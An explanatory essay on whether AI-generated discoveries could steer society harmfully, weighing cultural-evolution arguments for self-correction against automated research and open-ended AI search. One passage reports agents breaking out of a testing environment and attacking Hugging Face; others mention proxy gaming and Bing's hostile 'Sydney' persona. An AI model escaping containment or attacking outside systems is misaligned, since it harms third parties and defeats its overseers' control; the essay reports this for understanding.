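# Could AI-generated discoveries steer society in harmful directions, and how do they differ from human innovation?

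## From AI as a research instrument to AI as a source of discoveries

An AI-generated discovery is a result, design or hypothesis whose main idea came from an AI system rather than from a person using the system as an instrument. Examples now include drug candidates, mathematical proofs and some of the ideas behind new AI models. Whether such discoveries could push a society in a harmful direction depends partly on how they differ from human ones. Some writers hold that human innovation corrects itself through cumulative cultural evolution, in which knowledge builds up over generations as people copy and alter what works and drop what does not. They doubt that automated discovery corrects itself in the same way.

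Attempts to automate discovery are much older than today's language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. A later program, BACON, rediscovered known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. Adam, a later laboratory robot that King helped to build, stored competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles, though it worked only in one narrow, highly structured area of biology. Much of the change since then is that language models can search the literature, write code and operate tools in many fields, without specialists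 first translating each field into logic.

### Three roles

AlphaFold is the standard example of AI as an instrument. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and its database covers more than 200 million proteins. People defined the problem, chose the training data and decided what would count as success, which is why King writes that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy". When a biologist uses one of these structures to work out how a disease develops, the biologist makes the discovery.

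An AI proposer suggests what to test next. Co-Scientist, a set of cooperating AI agents that run on Google's Gemini model, generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how it suggested existing medicines and other compounds as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers set the objective and chose which candidates to test on four lines of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One compound that Co-Scientist had suggested acted most strongly on one line and more weakly on two others. It is still unknown whether the compound would help a patient, because tests on cells in a dish cannot show that.

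An autonomous researcher chooses, runs and writes up a study. The AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research, covers the whole path from idea to manuscript. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more recent case. The company gave a group of agents running on its model Claude the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

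Some researchers prefer finer scales. King uses six levels, from a plain calculating tool at level 0 to a system at level 5 that identifies important problems on its own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey with a five-level scale, puts The AI Scientist on the top level because the results of one step shape the next. King finds the insights of such systems largely incremental. Both assessments can be right, since the scales measure how little people intervene, not how good the work is. King points out that important discoveries can come from systems at level 3, and that work done at level 5 can be trivial or wrong.

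### Where things stand in late 2026

The most detailed figures concern AI research itself, because the leading laboratories have started to publish data about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks, among other measures, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The index weights tasks by the working time they would take a person, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact number deserves some caution. 杨, in *Claude已"主导"Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that AI at least collaborated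 on more than 90% of the tasks and worked with full autonomy on none.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

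METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

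These numbers don't measure who had the ideas, which is what determines whether a discovery is AI-generated. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the company's agents produced, and that people still set priorities and judged results. By November the picture was less clear. OpenAI staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. So discoveries that were at least partly AI-generated have probably already gone into a model that the public uses.

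### Question, check and uptake

Before an AI system's output affects society, people or systems choose the question, check the answer, and decide whether to use it.

Choosing questions sets the research direction, meaning which questions get worked on. Whoever chooses the question usually also chooses the proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the scoring rubric in Anthropic's experiment. People have kept more control over choosing questions than over any other part of research. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), an economics working paper, describes AI as a strong aid to design and a subtler aid to posing questions. It treats human judgment as indispensable where data are sparse, but this is an assumption of its model that the paper doesn't test.

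There are early signs that human control over the direction of research is loosening. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in the wrong direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative. However, choosing the next step in an investigation is a much smaller task than deciding what is worth investigating.

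Checking determines whether an AI-generated answer is correct. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check because a reader can go through a proof line by line, whereas a claim about patients may need years of trials. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a research network, argues that the gap between what AI systems can propose and what people can trust now limits autonomous science more than the models' raw ability does. AI systems now do some of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs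 behind past incidents on its chat service.

Uptake is the adoption of a discovery by people, firms or governments. It can require only one person's approval. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Uptake of a new medicine, however, involves regulators, insurers and thousands of doctors.

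Whether a discovery is correct, whether people adopt it and whether it does good are separate questions. Journals contain many correct results that nobody uses, people sometimes adopt false results, and a discovery can be verified and adopted and still do no good.

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI system choose its own research questions from ten years of patient records. The system controls only the choice of question. Staff statisticians recheck every finding, and a committee of doctors votes on every change in treatment. The system finds that a lower dose of a certain sedative shortens the average stay by a day. The statisticians confirm this, and the committee adopts the lower dose. The finding is correct, but adopting it may not be beneficial. Length of stay is not a very good proxy for recovery, and patients who leave a day earlier need a day of nursing at home. That work falls on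 relatives, who don't appear in the records. This is external harm, meaning damage to people other than the one who adopts the innovation.

Over the years the system investigates hundreds of questions about doses, which the records describe in detail, but none about damp housing or loneliness, which the records don't include. The doctors and statisticians do their jobs well throughout.

If the doctors instead choose the questions and the system alone checks the answers, with the committee still voting, then any neglect of damp housing results from the doctors' own choices. The risk from the system is that it lets a false result through. Saying that humans remain "in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying which decisions they make and what they can see when they make them.

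### Four routes to harm

One route to harm is a single discovery that can do great damage even if hardly anyone uses it, such as a method for making a pathogen more contagious. Most bad innovations have to spread before they do much harm, which gives people time to notice. With such a pathogen, one laboratory accident could be enough, so a check that works only after adoption comes too late. The danger grows when software controls the laboratory equipment directly, and King lists this link between scientific reasoning and dangerous physical actions among the risks of AI scientists.

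A skewed set of questions can do harm even when every finding is sound, as in the hospital, because whole subjects may go unstudied if they suit the machines or the available data less well. Agrawal and colleagues describe returns to AI that vary by field, with data-rich biology at one end and physics, where anomalies are sparse, at the other. If money and talent follow those returns, research will change direction even though nobody decided that it should. This kind of harm is hard to detect because there is no faulty product to recall.

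Discoveries that would each be welcome on their own may also arrive faster than laws, training and defences can adjust. Computer security offers a small early example. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding such flaws to repairing them fast enough. Defenders want to know about flaws, but a long list of known flaws is dangerous while they remain unrepaired.

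The remaining route to harm is that people use results they don't understand. A firm or a ministry may adopt a method because it scores well, even though nobody knows why it works. The result may be correct within the range where people tested it, but they can't tell when it will stop working. An Anthropic employee described the feeling on days when everything breaks: "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." AI did not create this problem, since doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing how they act, but it could make such results far more common.

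These routes can combine. For instance, a fast pace leaves less time for understanding, and a skewed set of questions may omit the safety research that would have shown a result to be dangerous.

In deliberate misuse, by contrast, a person wants to cause harm and uses AI to do it, as when a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon. A rough test is to ask whether the harm would still occur if everyone involved meant well. In the hospital example, it would. Screening users and restricting access may stop the terrorist, but would not protect the relatives who nurse patients at home. The two kinds of harm overlap when a discovery is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. An AI system may find a dangerous result during honest research, and someone else may later misuse it.

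Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the line between people misusing AI agents and the agents themselves misbehaving is starting to blur as models work alone for longer. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. The agents' own actions caused that harm, rather than a discovery that other people took up.

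## The argument that human innovation corrects itself

The argument that human innovation corrects itself draws on the study of cultural evolution. According to this argument, societies tend to notice and drop harmful innovations, before or after they spread.

### How culture accumulates

Researchers who study cultural change define culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can change how they behave, including recipes, songs, tools and scientific theories. They describe cultural change in terms of variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the presence of different versions of a practice. Transmission passes a practice from one person to another through watching, teaching or reading. Selection makes some versions more common than others because more people adopt them. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each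 from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added a new way to fight, the printing press changed how ideas travelled, and a revived interest in Classical ideals changed which art people preferred.

Cultural change doesn't have to build up to anything. First names go in and out of fashion without getting any better. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the many definitions that researchers use and proposed four core criteria for a cumulative process:

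1. Someone changes a behaviour or one of its products, such as a tool.
2. Other individuals learn the change from them.
3. The change improves performance.
4. All of this happens repeatedly, so that performance keeps improving over time.

Even pigeons can meet these criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, over five "generations". By the end, these birds flew shorter routes than birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat improves on the practice, so it isn't cumulative.

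Human culture goes further. People combine separate inventions and put old ones to new uses, as with Viagra, which began as a treatment for angina. Some inventions also create a need for others, as cars did for rubber tyres. Human technology has no obvious end point, unlike a pigeon's route, which can't get shorter than a straight line.

Much depends on what "improves" means. Mesoudi and Thornton define performance as whatever people want from a practice, given how they think and feel, such as a sharper blade or a more attractive dress. They treat performance as a proxy for fitness but accept that the two can differ, since a practice may bring its users wealth or status while leaving them with fewer surviving children. The criteria don't require an improvement to benefit anyone except the person who adopts it.

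### The premises of the built-in check

The argument for a built-in check adds some claims about how people innovate. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Human innovations come in small steps, so people can compare a new version with the old one and go back if necessary.
2. They spread slowly, so early users run into the problems while most people are still doing without them.
3. Many independent people try them, so one person's mistake or good luck doesn't settle the matter.
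4. People at least partly understand them, so they can tell where an innovation is likely to fail and how to mend it.
5. The people who make them live with the results and answer for them, which gives them a reason to be careful.
6. Therefore, human societies tend to notice and drop harmful innovations before the damage becomes very large.

AI-generated discoveries may lack several of these features, in which case societies would catch fewer of the harmful ones.

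Published versions of this argument are more limited. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that practices and beliefs have always depended on human hosts, so a practice that severely weakened its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. They describe this as a far from perfect guardrail against the most extreme cases. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, similarly calls it "weak but real".

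In this weaker version, mistakes are corrected when whole communities fail, even if no one notices the mistake. This is a very harmful way to correct a mistake, and it requires other communities that didn't make the same one. If every hospital in the world adopted a harmful method within a year, no unaffected hospitals would be left to outcompete the rest.

### What changes when an AI system makes the discovery

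Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection at once: programs produce new designs and strategies, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems influence what people see and whom they learn from. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) also predicts that AI will mediate more and more of all three. Brinkmann and colleagues call their predictions tentative conjectures, and they wrote in 2023, before AI agents were running whole studies. Their framework covers songs and news feeds as well as science, but it is useful for examining the argument's premises.

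Human innovation involves more than small steps. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes refining a technique from starting to use a new natural effect. Hunters can sharpen a wooden spear only until the point becomes too fragile. Hardening the wood with heat uses an additional effect and starts a new round of refinement.

The history of the bicycle shows why the size of the step may not matter much for safety. Makers attached pedals to the front wheel, and because a larger wheel travelled further with each turn of the pedals, they enlarged it in small steps until bicycles became dangerously unstable. The eventual solution was a jump, the chain drive, which separated the size of the wheel from the speed of the bicycle. People were probably protected because the riders themselves noticed when a bicycle was unstable.

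AI systems can make larger jumps. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and found better strategies than those of human players. Brinkmann and colleagues call such solutions "culturally alien" because they don't grow out of a human tradition. People therefore have no slightly earlier version to compare them with. But a bad Go strategy is easy to recognize because it loses games, whereas the flaws of a new farming method may take years to appear. Language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learn mainly from human text. King judged the insights of today's research agents to be largely incremental, though such judgments go out of date quickly.

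AI more directly affects how many innovations arrive at once than how fast each one spreads. AI-generated discoveries do not necessarily spread faster than human ones, since a new drug still needs trials if an AI discovers it, and a software update written by a person can reach every user overnight. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They call this learned resistance cultural "antibodies", and they expect faster change to leave less time for it to develop.

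Independent trial matters for a reason that a simple model makes precise. In a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky ones are better, and the next generation copies the best of those. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, extend this model to people who use AI. If the most skilled person has skill z, a learner's new skill z′ is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the best of several attempts:

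z′ ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

Here α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the results vary. On average, a learner reaches z − α + 0.58β, and the best of N learners reaches z − α + β(0.58 + ln N). Skill therefore grows from one generation to the next if β(0.58 + ln N) is larger than α. This condition is easier to meet when many people try and their results vary widely.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the loss and the variation. In their main comparison, taking advice from AI but doing the work oneself cuts the loss by 20% and the variation by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work cuts both by half. The following figures apply those percentages to 1,000 learners, with α = 10 and β = 2 chosen for illustration. They show skill relative to the person everyone copied.

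| How learners use AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −8.8 | +5.0 |
| AI advises | −6.9 | +6.2 |
| AI does the work | −4.4 | +2.5 |

Letting AI do the work is best for the average learner but worst for progress, because progress depends on the best learner. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the population in which AI did the work led at first, but the population that took advice overtook it after 18 generations.

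This result depends on the assumption that AI makes people's work more alike. Zhong and colleagues base that assumption largely on studies of writing and other creative tasks, and in their model AI helps people learn rather than making discoveries itself. A system that explores as widely as AlphaGo Zero might increase variation instead. Brinkmann and colleagues write that AI could combine ideas from communities that never talk to each other, but that a few similar models could also dominate and reduce diversity.

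People are also less independent than this argument assumes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses cases in which researchers made the same discovery at nearly the same time without working together. Publication data can help predict such cases because the researchers were working in overlapping areas of thought. If two teams share the same assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The problem would probably be worse if a thousand laboratories relied on one AI model, since they might all miss the same error.

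People often get by with very little understanding. Some laboratory experiments suggest that a community can gradually improve a tool by copying whoever succeeds, even though nobody knows why the tool works. Scientists usually aim for more understanding than that. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people have to compress their knowledge into rules and theories short enough to learn, whereas machines can handle far more raw data. Since AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well, scientists may put their effort into collecting data for better models instead of refining theories about how atoms interact. The predictions might be excellent, but a theory often also helps people work out where its own predictions will fail.

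In *What AI needs to accelerate the way humans innovate* (2026), the anthropologist Bentley argues for keeping human experts involved. Bentley recalls a fellow student whose professor had told him to make a door socket by pecking at a slab of sandstone with a rounded stone. After a couple of weeks and about 10,000 blows, the slab broke. The student was learning individually, by trial and error. Bentley holds that technology advances when people combine different kinds of expertise, and someone who had worked with sandstone could perhaps have warned the student early on. The argument is strongest where experts know things that nobody has written down, since an AI system can't easily learn those from text. It is weaker in a field like Go, where a program surpassed the experts without learning anything from them.

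Finally, an AI system doesn't answer for its discoveries. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also objects to calling them scientists. Scientists who use these agents should oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and respond to questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

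If scientists accept these duties, there is always someone to ask about a result. But that person may not have had the idea, and may have little to say if nobody understands why the result holds. The duties also don't make scientists live with the consequences of their work. Human inventors often avoid the consequences too, or bear only a tiny share of the harm, as with leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

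### Institutions that depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues also make a broader argument about institutions. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because institutions need people to function. Companies need people as customers and as workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse an order.

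If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if nobody intends harm. A government that no longer needs educated workers, for example, loses one of its reasons to pay for schools.

The best historical evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can act more independently of their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions may survive when a state becomes less dependent on its citizens. Norway is a limited test, though, because its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

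Kulveit and colleagues mention research as another area where the argument might apply, but don't develop the idea. If a chemical company employs 200 chemists, any of them might object to a dangerous product, refuse to work on it or tell a journalist. If AI agents did the chemistry just as well with five people supervising them, fewer people would see the product before it went on sale, and the company could more easily replace anyone who resigned in protest. This seems to be one of the more plausible ways automated discovery could weaken the built-in check, because it assumes only that there are many human chemists and that the company needs them, not that they have better judgment than AI.

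Still, dependence on people has never guaranteed good outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies relying entirely on human participation have committed genocide. Participation also mainly protects the people an institution needs. In the hospital example, the relatives who nursed patients at home had little influence over the hospital even before it used AI.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of what might happen in culture in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online and journalists wrote about it, and companies then trained later models on this text. People could then get other companies' models to behave similarly with a few lines of prompting. Sahoo describes this as a small case of "memetic capture", in which AI agents displace people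 from creating and selecting culture until people can no longer recognise that it has happened.

Sydney isn't a very good example of that. It spread because people found it fascinating, but they quickly recognised that something was wrong, and companies changed their models to prevent such behaviour. If anything, this looks like the built-in check working. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the actual harm was small.

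In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) question whether AI systems participate in culture. They see large models mainly as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, which makes the models more like writing than like a new kind of mind. If so, people still do the innovating and selecting, but with a better tool. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a position in between, describing generative AI as an independent source of innovation but noting that people influence how AI systems develop by choosing among them.

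Farrell and colleagues' view fits a chatbot that summarises published research better than it fits an agent that runs its own experiments, because an experiment can produce information that nobody had before. Human choice among AI systems is also an imperfect safeguard. Brinkmann and colleagues report that language models tend to repeat their users' stated views, so people who choose the system they like best may end up with one that agrees with them when they are wrong.

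### Why harmful innovations can spread anyway

There is a more basic problem with the argument. All five premises can be true of an innovation that spreads and does harm.

Suppose a farmer discovers a slightly better way to control weeds. The farmer gains 10 units, but each of ten neighbours loses 2 units because of the run-off, so the village as a whole loses 10 units. The other farmers see this farmer doing unusually well but don't see the village's total loss, so they copy the technique.

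Researchers call this payoff-biased copying, which means copying whoever appears to be doing best. Zhong and colleagues use a common formula for the probability that person i copies person k:

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(z_k − z_i)))

Here z is how well each person is doing and δ is how strongly people respond to differences in success. Suppose δ is 0.2, and that farmers with and without the technique suffer equally from their neighbours' run-off, so that users' z is always 10 units higher. A farmer without the technique who compares results with a user copies the user 88% of the time, while a user who compares results with a farmer without the technique gives it up only 12% of the time.

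Once everyone has adopted the discovery, each farmer has ten neighbours who use it, and so gains 10 units but loses 20. Everyone is then 10 units worse off than before the discovery. But a farmer who gives it up alone loses the 10-unit gain, still suffers the full 20-unit loss from the neighbours, and looks like the least successful farmer in the village, so nobody else gives it up.

The technique was a small step and may have spread slowly. Many farmers tried it for themselves and may have understood exactly how it worked, and its inventor lived in the village. None of this prevented the harm, because the people who suffered it had no influence over the people who decided whether to use the technique. The example would be the same whether a farmer or an AI system had discovered it.

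Selection can also go wrong in ways other than external harm. Mesoudi and Thornton cite models in which harmful practices spread because they are more visible than better alternatives. In others, people copy the wealthy or the prestigious, and the signs of status become increasingly extreme. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with natural selection, which favours reproduction and promotes animals' welfare only as a side effect.

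Competition between groups sometimes corrects the problem. If the next village never adopts the technique, its farmers are 10 units better off, and people may eventually copy them or move there. Zhong and colleagues find something similar in their model of AI use. When everyone learns from everyone else, the people who let AI do the work take over, even though this slows the whole population's progress. But when people learn mostly within their own group, competition between groups can favour those who only take advice from it. This requires strong boundaries between groups, which the internet tends to weaken.

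The argument also holds only if the harm stays inside the group. If the run-off flows to a village downstream, each user of the technique brings the upstream village 10 units and causes ten people downstream to lose 2 units each. Competition between the villages then favours the harmful technique.

### Laws, liability and norms

Defenders of the built-in check can reply that copying isn't the only influence on farmers, since courts can also make them pay for damage. If each user has to compensate the neighbours in full, the technique loses 10 units instead of earning 10. Payoff-biased copying then works against it, because farmers who avoid it do better. Even partial compensation can be enough, since the technique stops being worthwhile once farmers expect to pay for more than half the damage.

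Norms can have a similar effect. Shah (2026), in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, argues that a technology needs a "social licence", or public acceptance, and cites the British backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s as an example. AI may face a similar reaction. In a survey Shah cites, 41% of the public were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. But a backlash depends on what people believe about a technology, and those beliefs may be wrong. The British case is evidence that public opinion can hold a technology back, but it doesn't establish whether that technology was harmful.

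This reply is good, but it changes the argument. The check now depends on people who measure the damage, trace it to its source and have the power to act on it, rather than arising naturally from how people innovate. Some of the institutions around innovation don't try to do this. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that inventors bear costs which copiers avoid, and that patents help solve this problem by ensuring that inventors benefit. A patent on the weed-control technique would reward its inventor without deducting anything for the neighbours' losses.

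AI could make these tasks harder or easier. If five new farming methods arrive in the same season and nobody knows how any of them works, the neighbours will struggle to prove which one damaged their crops. But an AI system could also compare water samples and harvests from hundreds of farms and find a pattern that no single farmer would notice. Somebody would have to pay for that analysis, and the farmers who profit from the technique have no reason to.

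Those who profit may also try to influence the institutions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. They warn that the links between the economy, the state and culture can spread a problem as easily as correct it.

Sahoo goes further and argues that people may not object to harmful cultural change, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. Sahoo therefore wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers, and wants developers to get approval in advance for new kinds of AI systems that affect culture by showing that they are safe. The claim that people wouldn't notice harm is hard to test, because a lack of complaints could equally mean that there was no harm. Requiring approval in advance would also delay innovations that would have helped everyone.

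But there is a case for approval in advance even if people notice the harm. The farmers lose nothing by banning the technique before anyone in the village uses it, but once a few have adopted it, those farmers have a reason to oppose a ban because each would lose 10 units.

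## The argument that open-ended AI is hard to steer

Approving an innovation in advance works only if somebody can foresee what it will do. That may be especially difficult with open-ended AI, which keeps producing results that an observer finds new and can still learn from. Several groups of researchers argue that such a system would be hard to steer, and some also conclude that it would be dangerous. The claim that it would be dangerous needs its own argument and is considerably less well supported.

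### How an open-ended search works

Most machine learning starts with a fixed goal, such as labelling photographs correctly, and adjusts a program to perform better at it. An open-ended search usually has no final goal. A program generates variants of what it already has, judges which are interesting, and builds on those.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of POET, a system that applies this method to virtual obstacle courses. POET makes small random changes to the courses, trains an agent on each one, and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Agents eventually manage courses that they can't learn by practising on them directly, because skills from other courses turn out to help. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know beforehand which skills those will be, but this also makes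 it hard to predict where the search will end up.

Judging what is interesting is the difficult part. A household robot could spend forever arranging cutlery in slightly new ways, all of them learnable but almost none worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed leaving this judgment to a language model, which they call a model of interestingness, because such models have learned from vast amounts of text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

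Their program first measures how quickly an agent's success rate on each task is changing and favours the fastest-changing tasks. The language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring, and the program makes each boring task 1,000 times less likely to come up. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring variants, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

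| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Useful tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interestingness | 82 | 14 |

The model of interestingness clearly helped, but it is still a proxy. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show flaws once a system optimises against it. For example, if they trained a program to invent tasks that the language model rates as interesting, the program might learn to produce tasks that only look interesting. The Crafter experiment didn't test this, because the language model only sorted a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the model regularly with new human judgments.

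Even a perfect model of interestingness wouldn't be enough to keep open-ended AI from harmful discoveries, because interesting results aren't necessarily beneficial. Many biologists would be fascinated to learn which mutations make a virus more contagious, but that knowledge could also be used to cause harm.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict a system's results. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results, and let E stand for the average over chance. A system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

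- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later result T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The observer's predictions of any given future result improve with more learning, but if the learning stops at any point, even more surprising results will always follow.

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why both novelty and learnability matter. A television showing random static is learnable, because a viewer can gradually work out how the dots are distributed. After that, no later picture is harder to predict than any other, so the novelty runs out. If someone instead keeps switching the television to random, unrelated channels, the viewer may keep seeing new things, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

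A productive research lab comes closer to meeting both conditions. Suppose a student at another university reads the lab's papers in order and tries to predict later ones. The numbers below are made up and follow the rule ℓ(t, T) = (T − t)/5.

| Papers read so far | Error in predicting paper 40 | Error in predicting paper 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 |

The errors grow from left to right, which is novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which is learnability.

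Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse can't learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student could find them new and learn from them. If a system's results become too complicated for people to follow, it stops being open-ended for people, though another AI system might still learn from it. Hughes and colleagues therefore think that designers need to make sure people can still understand the results, both for safety and because people can't make much use of results they don't understand.

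An open-ended search can also keep surprising experts while missing something basic. Researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat versions of a superhuman Go program. The program had explored the game far beyond human knowledge but had not explored all of it.

Researchers still disagree about how to define open-endedness, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a newer definition. It is also unclear how close current systems are to being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models trained on a fixed body of data were not, because an observer who had learned the patterns in that data would eventually find nothing new. Agents have since become better at research without a fixed target. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, report that a simulated community of AI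 agents met 62.7% of the criteria drawn from three recent papers, compared with 14–21% for other systems. But rediscovering what people had already found doesn't show that a system would keep making discoveries indefinitely.

### The gap between intention and result

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why designers have little direct control over an open-ended search. They distinguish what the designers want (the ideal objective), what the program rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the agents that emerge from the search pursue (the agent incentives).

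In an ordinary machine-learning project, the explicit incentives are usually close to the ideal objective. Designers who want a program to label photographs correctly can reward correct labels. In an open-ended search, the incentives are more of a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds.

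The paper uses biological evolution as a case study, imagining that someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection to that goal. It still produced humans, who are intelligent but don't devote their lives to reproducing, since they want sex but use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues think that love, justice and most other things of moral worth became possible because humans could go beyond what evolution rewarded. If so, a search can depart from its explicit incentives and still produce something good. However, this is only one case, and humans are not neutral judges of how well they turned out.

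The evidence on how well people can steer living systems is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and a breeding experiment made foxes tame in 30 generations. But people also released cane toads in Australia to deal with a problem, and the toads devastated local ecosystems without solving it. One difference may be that breeders choose which animals reproduce in every generation and can keep the rest away from the outside world, while nobody had that control over the toads. This suggests that people can sometimes steer a search whose outcome they can't predict if they can intervene at each step and contain the results. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

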